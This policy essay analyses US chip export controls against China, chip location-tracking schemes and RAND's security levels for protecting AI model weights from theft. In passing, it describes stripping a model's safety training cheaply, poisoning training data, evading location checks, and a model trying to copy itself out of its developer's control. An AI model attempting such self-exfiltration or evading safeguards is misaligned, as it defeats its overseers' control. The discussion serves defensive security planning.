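Anthropic writes that the computing output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Those figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published in December 2025. The paper makes generous assumptions about Huawei, including that its production will double to four million chips in 2027. The percentage still falls because Nvidia's output grows faster.

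A newer estimate from Epoch AI agrees for 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, and Huawei's chips are much weaker. Measured in units of one H100, a Nvidia chip from 2022, the comparison is

880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent

Huawei's main problem is a shortage of the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

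The other figure, an elevenfold American advantage in compute, is harder to trace. Anthropic attributes it to "one study", which it doesn't name in the text, and says the advantage would be that large if the United States strengthened its restrictions. AI Frontiers put the ratio in April 2026 at between 9 and 12 to 1, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put it at roughly 10 to 1. If these figures measure the same thing, tighter controls would preserve the present ratio rather than raise it.

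Estimates that count only new production give higher ratios, because they exclude the many American chips China still has from earlier years. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. It estimated that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips, would reduce that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. American decisions about sales therefore affect the balance much more than anything Huawei is likely to build by 2028.

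### Jeffrey Ding's reply

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies how technologies spread through economies and armies. In his newsletter, ChinAI, he compares Anthropic's paper to religious dogma and questions seven of its assumptions.

Ding begins with the date. In January 2025, Dario Amodei forecast 2026 or 2027 in a similar essay about two possible futures. Sixteen months later, the forecast year had moved to 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have been telling him the whole time that AGI is two years away.

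The criticism is only partly fair. Anthropic expects transformative AI to *have arrived* by 2028, so an arrival in late 2027 would fit both its paper and the earlier forecast. But the paper doesn't mention that forecast, so readers can't tell whether the expected date has changed.

Ding's more important objection is that AI could arrive on time and still take decades to change the balance of power. He studied more than ten technologies with many uses and found that all of them spread slowly. Electricity transformed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He sees early signs of the same difficulty in an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work. Their main job became designing the conditions in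 which AI agents could work, and an army would have far more to reorganise than a team of three.

He also doubts that China would put equally good models to use faster than the United States. Chinese businesses, for example, have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

If the effects take ten years or more, the controls look worse, because they may push China to develop its own advanced chips and rearrange its supply chains so that later controls don't work. Suppose controls deny China 10 units of compute every year, but also spur its chipmakers to produce 3 extra units in the first year, 6 in the second, 9 in the third and so on. After two years, China would have 11 fewer units in total than it would have had without the controls, but after ten years it would have 65 more.

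Ding's other objections concern what Anthropic thinks would follow from losing the lead. He rejects the choice between American leadership and worldwide repression, and compares it to the old belief that the internet would make every country democratic. American companies offer Chinese models to their customers, so the two countries' AI industries aren't as separate as they are in the scenarios. Ding accepts that Chinese law might give the government early access to a hacking model, but finds the law ambiguous. He isn't convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer.

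### How well the reply holds up

Ding's history is good evidence about whole economies, but some of the harms Anthropic fears require only one capable user. An intelligence agency could use a model that finds software flaws without first reorganising an army. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That was a defensive use, and Ding notes that many of the systems tested were fairly well protected. But the encryption weaknesses announced in December 2026 were also found using models that only two companies had.

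Faster AI progress strengthens Anthropic's case for the 2028 date. Five months after Ding wrote, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. This finding is weaker evidence against slow diffusion, because AI spreads more easily in an AI company than almost anywhere else.

The evidence on China's chip industry is mixed. Forkast reports that Bernstein Research expects Chinese-made chips to supply 55 per cent of the country's market in 2027, up from 17 per cent in 2023. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said the company had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei. This is roughly what Ding predicted. However, domestic share can rise simply because imports fall. If a country makes 17 of the 100 chips it uses and then loses most of its imports, those 17 might be more than half of the chips it has left.

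Huawei's production has grown from about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI expects its chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, partly because of controls on chipmaking equipment. Chip controls raise demand for Huawei's products, while equipment controls limit how many it can make and how good they are. Using both reduces the drawback that Ding worries about, at least for now. Huawei's main hope of making up for its older equipment is to stack processing circuits vertically, and its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030.

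The chip controls will probably work for the rest of this decade, but their effect after that is much less certain. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 has to weigh the later drawbacks, which someone who expects it by 2028 can mostly ignore. The expected date therefore matters more here than it did for the two hypothetical forecasters choosing a safeguard, because the drawbacks of chip controls may keep growing after the government adopts them.

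### Export policy in December 2026

According to AI Central, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and repeatedly tightened the rules until January 2025. Policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, a rule replaced a presumption against such sales with case-by-case review, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

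By 11 May, three days before Anthropic's paper, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. It also reports that a scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, increased support for tighter controls. The scandal probably increased that support more than any argument about 2028 did.

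In early December, the position on each route was:

| Route to American technology | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the best chips | AI Overwatch Act | Not yet law |
| Smuggling chips | Chip Security Act | Not yet law |
| Renting chips abroad | Commerce Department rule | In force since 19 November |
| Buying chipmaking equipment | Match Act | Not yet law |

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. An earlier version of the Match Act would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current version would let them do so with American permission.

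Eastland reports that the Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban. The difference matters for Anthropic's argument because an 18-month ban starting in December 2026 could lapse in June 2028.

The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100s, and data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that share work. A company could perhaps rent 700 H100s in each of twenty separate data centres to run models, but linking them to train one large model would exceed the limit.

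The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power wasn't an export, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. If a court decided that the department needed that bill to regulate remote access, the loophole would reopen until Congress acted.

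Another option is to sell China a limited number of chips. AI Frontiers proposes selling only chips about as good as China's own, and few enough to keep the American advantage at around 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would allow sales only while the ratio is at least 10 to 1. This trigger-based rule requires a reliable measurement of the ratio, which nobody has. For 2025, the administration estimated Huawei's production at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated it at 800,000. The government couldn't correct a mistake by recalling chips that China already had.

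The reasoning about the valley and the dam favours selling later here, because chips held back this year can still be sold next year. But lost customers may also be hard to win back. If Chinese programmers get used to writing for Huawei's chips, they will have the same reason to stay with Huawei that typists had to stay with QWERTY.

### How a chip advantage wears away

An advantage in compute loses value as training methods improve. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, write that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A follower with an eleventh of the leader's compute can match a model the leader trains today once the requirement has halved about three and a half times:

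8 × log₂ 11 ≈ 28 months

The 28-month estimate assumes that the follower gets the same methods as the leader. Better methods help the leader too, so the follower stays 28 months behind while the ratio stays at 11 to 1. But the leader is the only one with a particular new ability for just those 28 months. If an American company trained a new kind of hacking model in May 2026, a Chinese developer could match it by September 2028.

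The follower will usually be buying more chips as well. If its compute doubles every year, better methods and extra chips together give it the equivalent of two and a half doublings a year, and the delay falls to about 17 months, near the middle of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24.

The RAND rate stops in 2023, and methods may be improving faster now. Benchmark scores aren't the same as efficiency, but if methods have sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR found in Anthropic's scores, the halving time is now a little over four months:

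| Follower's compute | Delay if the requirement halves every 8 months | Delay if it halves every 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 28 months | 15 months |
| Doubles every year | 17 months | 11 months |

When AI is progressing quickly, a shorter delay can still mean a large difference in ability, because more happens each month. But it gives governments less time, and legislatures don't speed up when AI progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. This matters because Anthropic wants the lead partly to give democracies time to set rules.

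The formula also gives the United States a much longer lead than it actually has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes the United States has five times China's compute, which would mean a 19-month lead at the RAND rate, but expects Chinese developers to be only three to six months behind. One reason is that both countries' chips are divided among many companies and uses. Suppose five American companies shared the country's compute equally, while China gave all of its compute to one developer. An elevenfold national advantage would then shrink to 2.2 to 1 between the largest developers, or a lead of about nine months. Chinese developers shorten the lead further by renting chips and copying models.

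Export controls also account for only part of the compute gap. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. At the RAND rate, a factor of 1.6 corresponds to a little over five months. Much of the rest of the gap comes from US companies spending more. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

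The calculation depends most on whether the follower gets the leader's training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these are harder to protect than model weights, because they are often simple enough to pass on in a conversation. If American companies kept their methods secret, Chinese companies would have to find their own, with less compute for experiments. The American lead would then be longer than the formula gives.

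Compute is still valuable after the follower has caught up on methods, because it determines how many copies of a model a country can run. RAND compares these copies to employees: a country with ten times the compute can put about ten times as many to work. The country keeps this advantage for as long as it has that much more compute.

### Chips that are already in use

A government could require manufacturers to build in mechanisms for locating AI chips or limiting what they do. Supporters of acting early argue that every year of sales without such mechanisms adds chips that will stay in use for years, much as a new coal plant commits its owner to future emissions.

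How much a delay matters depends on how fast sales grow. Suppose that chips last five years and that every chip sold after a certain date has the mechanism. The share of chips in use that have it would be:

| Time since the rule began | Constant sales | Sales double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 52% |
| 2 years | 40% | 77% |
| 3 years | 60% | 90% |

When chip sales grow fast, even a late rule soon covers most chips, which weakens the argument for hurrying. But if 10 per cent of chips remain uncovered, that can still be a very large number. When sales double every year, a one-year delay also adds about as many uncovered chips as all the earlier years combined.

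The argument is weaker still if governments can regulate chips after they are sold. The November rule does this for rentals. A data centre abroad may need a licence for chips it already has if it starts renting them to a Chinese company (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Owners can also install tracking software on chips they bought years ago. The only chips that later measures can never cover are those that need a hardware change and those whose owners won't cooperate. The second group includes smuggled chips, which the government most wants to find.

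### How location checks work

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several ways to check where AI chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, or an American company that operates the chips could certify that it still has them all. A third method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

In a typical design for verifying a chip's location, the chip holds a secret key. A trusted server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A server in Singapore would wait at least 38 milliseconds for an answer from Shanghai. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is by delaying the answer, but can't make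 it seem nearer.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The check fails if somebody extracts the key and puts it in another machine near the server. It also can't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia passes even if a company in China is renting it. If a chip never responds, it may be in China, in a warehouse or broken, and somebody has to go and find out which.

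Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, Eastland reports. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require newer companies that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to install its own tracking software if they are outside the United States. The software, Fleet Intelligence, locates chips using server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). So a rough check of location is evidently feasible. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but that is less than 2 per cent of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start.

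### What a law could achieve by 2028

The House's *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025), as introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks on exported chips. A House committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The version now headed for the defence bill would let the department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

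If that version keeps the 180 days and the president signs it at the end of December, the requirement will start by the end of June 2027. That is early enough to matter in 2028, though at first it would cover only new exports. The government's own costs are small. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the committee's version to require ten more staff and $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

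More ambitious mechanisms would take longer. The Senate bill of 2025 also called for a year of study of other ways to secure chips, followed by any new requirements over the next few years, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. On that schedule, a mechanism that needed a new chip design would probably reach customers after 2028. If the date is 2028, r in the act-or-wait rule is close to one for such a mechanism. Its supporters need to argue from a later date, which is reasonable but differs from Anthropic's argument.

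Even if tracking works, owners may not want a manufacturer or a foreign government to know where their computers are or to collect data from their servers. A narrower design could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a chip is in a permitted country.

Security is a harder problem, because hackers may also find any channel that a manufacturer can use to reach a chip. A hacker who gained control of a remote off switch could shut down many data centres at once, whereas if a location check fails, the government loses track of some chips. That is a good reason to require location checks well before anything that can disable a chip, and to let outsiders test both.

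Companies also worry that tracking would hurt sales. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that it could create new compliance costs for Nvidia. Some buyers might also prefer chips that no American agency can locate. Huawei can hardly take many of those customers while it lacks the memory to supply China. But the objection will become stronger if Chinese production grows, and losing those buyers would conflict with Anthropic's wish to see American AI adopted around the world.

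Ding raises a longer-term problem. If governments ever agree to limit AI, they may want to use the chips themselves to verify compliance. He thinks tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on this, though he allows that the controls may still be justified. If the Chinese government first encountered chip tracking as an American tool for holding China back, it would have an obvious reason to refuse it as part of a treaty.

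## Protecting AI models from theft before it matters

A country that can't get enough chips to train the best AI models could try to steal one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copied the weights would pay none of that, and could run such a model for less than half a cent per 750 words. One successful theft could cancel the lead that Anthropic, in its paper on 2028, hopes to keep with chip controls.

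### What a thief gains, and for how long

Nobody can take back a stolen copy of an AI model. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its day. The first involved Meta in 2023 and the second the French company Mistral in early 2024. Those leaks hardly matter now, because anybody can download better models for free.

The theft of a model's weights can't be undone, but the thief's advantage may fade. One term in Mosca's inequality is how long data must stay secret. For model weights, that is only until the thief could get an equally good model some other way. If a country's own developers are six months behind, stealing today's best model saves them six months.

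The harm can last much longer, depending on what the thief does in those six months. A new weapon developed with the stolen model would still be dangerous after a better model appears. The company's safeguards won't prevent such uses, because whoever holds the weights can retrain the model. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the non-profit Palisade Research, said in a February 2024 talk that the group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

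Research done with a stolen model also remains useful after the model is obsolete. If the model doubles the speed of a rival's AI research for six months, the rival does twelve months' work in that time and keeps the extra six months of progress. This is why the SL5 Task Force worries most about companies that are close to automating AI research.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* lists the resources that RAND assumes for the stronger attackers:

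| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Attackers' resources | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disloyal employees | About 10 people | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights but not copy them |
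| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, up to $1 billion | A network with no connection to the outside world |

RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at security level 3 (SL3), four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a state can get past any single layer 70 per cent of the time, it can get past two layers 49 per cent of the time, four layers 24 per cent and eight layers 6 per cent. These figures hold only if the layers are truly independent and protect every copy of the model, including any forgotten on a researcher's laptop.

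RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, saying only that one "could plausibly" claim that such a system would stop most top-priority operations. In 2024 it considered SL5 not yet possible. Its experts also disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second view is right, SL5 would prevent only part of the loss, which weakens the case for paying for it now.

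AI companies don't announce their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In February 2024, Ladish thought most were between SL2 and SL3. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some much lower. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. If these estimates are comparable, the industry has gained about half a level in a little over two years, and RAND expects the higher levels to take much more money and effort.

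Anthropic has some measures that go beyond SL3. It runs only approved programs on some systems, and it limits outgoing data with network controls, though SL4 requires hardware for this. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached its restricted model Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the limited release began. Using a model is different from having its weights, but a company that can't control who uses its most restricted model probably isn't close to keeping out a determined state.

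### What takes years

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers only measures that a company must plan years ahead. They call for starting now so that SL5 is available by 2028 or 2029, mainly because constructing secure buildings, changing chip designs and vetting staff are slow.

The buildings follow the US government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and shielding keeps electronic signals from escaping. Everybody enters through interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. A company can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre, because much of the shielding has to be built in from the start.

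Inside these rooms, the weights stay in a smaller "weight enclave", where hardware limits how much data can leave. The limit works because models go out of date. Suppose that the weights take up 5 terabytes and that the enclave can send out no more than 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the whole file would take

5,000,000,000,000 / 100,000 = 50 million seconds ≈ 19 months

By then the model would be much less worth stealing, even if nobody had noticed the theft. The same limit allows about 17,000 words out per second, which is plenty for research reports. But companies may want to train one model in several enclaves at once, which would require a far higher limit, and the draft does not solve that problem.

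The chips that run the model also have to protect it. They would decrypt data only inside the chip, block access from the computer that houses them and run only approved code. Designers must include these features before tapeout, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, so a company that asks for them too late must wait for a later generation. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the computer's main processor to help guard their memory, and because commercial chipmakers don't claim their chips can withstand physical attacks. A possible shortcut is to allow only operations that engineers have checked for leaks, which wouldn't need a chipmaker's help but might complicate the company's own software.

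Staff vetting has five tiers, starting with basic checks. At the highest tier, investigators interview the employee and referees, and the company monitors sensitive work closely and repeats the screening every 13 months. Private companies can use only records they may lawfully see, so the draft leaves open whether their vetting can ever be good enough to protect against a state. Government security clearances aren't an easy alternative. Thiergart says they take too long for the AI industry, which also depends on many people who aren't US citizens.

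People also have to learn to work under the new rules. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that an SL5 system would collapse under staff requests for exceptions if a security team simply announced it and told everyone to use it.

The Task Force asks companies to be able to adopt SL5 within six months, but not to work this way yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months, and warns that on the present path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. As well as writing standards, the Task Force is building prototypes of SL5 data centres with leading AI companies, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

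### Building the ability without using it

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, has proposed something similar on a national scale. Nevo now directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, 2026). The proposal, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), is a "national AI security sprint" that the White House would coordinate over two to three years.

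The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. It would then pay for small pilot centres that could run a model but not train a large one. Companies could also move a model to these centres if they discovered after training that it was dangerous. Full-size centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The National Security Agency and other agencies would test the defences of important AI systems every quarter.

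Nevo wants the country to have these tools ready without necessarily using them. Working under SL5 slows AI research, but preparing for it doesn't.

Suppose that preparing SL5 costs 10, that using it costs another 30, mostly in slower research, and that a theft would do damage of 200. There is a 30 per cent chance that a company will turn out to need SL5. Preparing and using it from the start costs 40. Preparing now and switching on only if the need arises has an expected cost of

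10 + 0.3 × 30 = 19

The company could also do nothing until it knows. If q is the chance that it would then be too late, the expected cost is

0.3 × [200q + 40(1 − q)] = 12 + 48q

which is more than 19 whenever q is above 15 per cent. If SL5 would prevent only half of the damage, the threshold rises to 39 per cent. When preparation takes years and the warning may come months ahead, q could easily be higher than either figure.

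Preparation also makes it possible to act on a signal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original 2023 policy as a set of if-then commitments, including stricter safeguards against theft once a model passed certain capability thresholds. In the earlier example of OpenAI's two goals, a three-year programme that began only after the research intern arrived would finish 21 months after the target date for the automated researcher. A company that had already prepared SL5 and needed six months to switch it on would be ready nine months before that date, even after taking the same three months to confirm the signal.

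### The latest start date

Nevo's two to three years and the Task Force's six months add up to a lead time of two and a half to three and a half years. RAND suggested in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable attackers could take, for example, five years to develop and install. Ladish repeated that figure but hoped it was wrong. Nobody has measured any of these numbers. Nevo's is the length of a proposed government programme, and RAND's is an example. They still give a rough idea of when work has to start:

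| The company needs SL5 by the end of | Two years to prepare, six months to switch on | Three years to prepare, six months to switch on | Five years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2025 | End of 2023 |
| 2029 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2026 | End of 2024 |
| 2035 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2032 | End of 2030 |
| 2045 | Mid-2043 | Mid-2042 | End of 2040 |

A company that hasn't started by December 2026 is too late for 2028 on all three estimates. For 2029, it has about six months left to start on the shortest estimate and is already late on the other two. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the effort was probably "about three years late". That matches the five-year estimate, because if human-level AI might arrive within two years, as she thought possible, a five-year programme should have started in 2022.

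But the parts of a programme like this start at different times. The Task Force began work in March 2025, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company had begun two "moonshot" security research projects by April 2026. A company that hurries might have secure buildings and vetted staff by the end of 2028 but not yet have secure enough chips. The act-or-wait rule treats a late safeguard as worthless, which is too harsh here. In the earlier example, a state gets past eight layers 6 per cent of the time. If only six are ready, it succeeds 12 per cent of the time, still far less than the 49 per cent with two.

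RAND lists urgent measures that most companies could put in place within about a year, such as keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights and hiring outsiders to test the defences. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends first protecting the most dangerous models that companies use internally, including versions without safeguards. Someone who expects automated researchers in 2027 has more reason to pay for these measures than for a building that will open in 2029.

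### If the need comes in 2045

Some of this work would still be useful if nobody needed SL5 until 2045, but the most expensive parts would age badly:

| Preparation | Probable value in 2045 |
|---|---|
| Limits on access, logs, checks on insiders | High, and useful every year until then against criminals and disloyal employees |
| Vetting procedures and the laws behind them | High |
| Security features in chip designs | High if designers carry them into each new generation |
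| Tested plans for a secure data centre | Moderate |
| The building itself | Low to moderate, since power and cooling for today's chips may not suit later ones |
| Chips bought for 2028 | None |
| Background checks on individual employees | None, since they expire within 18 months |

A government that expects a late date should therefore pay for the designs, the chip features and a pilot centre, but delay building the full-size centres. If it spent $20 billion on a centre that stood idle from 2029 to 2045, it would give up the roughly $44 billion that the money could have grown to at 5 per cent interest. Using the centre for other secret work in the meantime would reduce the waste.

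### The cost of slower research

Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said this wasn't a careful estimate. The time researchers lose may matter more than the money. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers who wait for approval to run experiments, can't take large results out of the secure network and have fewer colleagues to talk to. It argues that safety research might suffer most, because much of it consists of testing the newest model in many different ways, which requires wide access.

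RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

A leading company can weigh the delay caused by strict security against the risk of theft. Suppose the company is six months ahead and strict security slows its research by a quarter. It then loses three months of its lead every year, while a theft would erase all six months at once. If only the lead mattered and the security worked perfectly, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of a theft within the year was above 50 per cent. If security slowed research by a tenth, the threshold would be 20 per cent.

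This leaves out what a thief might do with the model, which is the main reason for governments to care. But it shows why a company might sensibly prepare security measures early and switch them on late. The Task Force's draft is also meant to limit the delay by requiring only the most capable models to stay in the enclaves and letting the experiments those models design run outside, under looser rules.

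### Rivals who do not follow

A thief needs only one model. Suppose that five companies have equally good models, and that a state has a 90 per cent chance of stealing from a company with today's security and a 5 per cent chance at SL5. If four companies reach SL5 and one doesn't, the chance that the state gets at least one model is

1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 92 per cent

If all five reach SL5, it is 23 per cent. The four careful companies would have slowed their own research for very little benefit until the fifth joined them.

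Nevo gives this kind of competition as one reason the market won't produce enough security. Another is that companies bear only part of the harm from a theft. Governments could pay for the security or require it. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a given level of security. RAND warns in a study of the government's role that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers. A rule that covered only companies with the most capable models would reduce that problem, though somebody would have to decide which models those are.

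Companies already make some of their plans depend on what other companies do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### Who gets inside

According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, if AI advances quickly, the US government would most likely start its own project or partner with one company, and stop everyone else from advancing further. The essay advises companies to have tight security ready so that the government will choose them. SL5 could then help put the most capable AI under one organisation, with only a few dozen people having access to the weights. The fewer people who have access, the fewer can notice or refuse an order to misuse the models. MacAskill's worry about a single international project applies here too.

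The same security also makes it harder for a small group to tamper with a model in secret, because two people have to approve sensitive operations. But this rule protects the public only if the two aren't working together. In the draft, a company's own security chief certifies its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any real assurance. Outside evaluators would help, but they would need vetting too, so a government that wants them inside an SL5 building should choose them before the company puts SL5 in place.

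### Open models and distillation

Protecting a model from theft helps only until someone else builds or publishes an equally good one. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that several groups will build AGI within a year of the first. If open models, whose weights anyone can download, are six months behind, no single model needs strong protection for more than six months. But the company will have a new best model by then, so it has to maintain the protection and use it for each new model.

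Thiergart thinks security would still matter if China caught up, because closely matched rivals have the strongest reason to sabotage each other. Sabotage may also be easier than theft. A company can restrict what leaves its network, but it has to bring in large amounts of data to train its models. The draft would have companies hold outside data in a separate area and screen it first, though it acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect data designed by a capable attacker to corrupt a model.

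SL5 could also help against a model that tried to copy itself out of the company's control, since the defences are largely the same. Thiergart doesn't think any system could contain superintelligence indefinitely, but she thinks strong containment could provide more time.

Training methods can leak even if the weights don't. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways this can happen and propose a separate set of five security levels for protecting the methods. A rival who learns a method still has to find the chips and pay for the training, so protecting the weights delays that rival.

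Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer puts many questions to a model, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, usually at much less than the original cost and without access to the original's weights. A company could have perfect SL5 security and still help its competitors through the product it sells. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how much any one account can use a model, and Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the things a company must protect. Such measures can slow distillation, but a company can't hide the outputs from paying customers.

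Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. SL5 is mainly for such models, since its isolated network has no outside customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI takes over research, more of a model's value will come from work inside the company, so the company would lose less money by keeping it off the market than it would today. But the public would have to wait for the benefits, and fewer outside researchers could look for faults. A company might compromise by keeping a model internal for six months and then selling it. If open models are six months behind, stolen weights would stop giving anyone an advantage at about the time the model went on sale.
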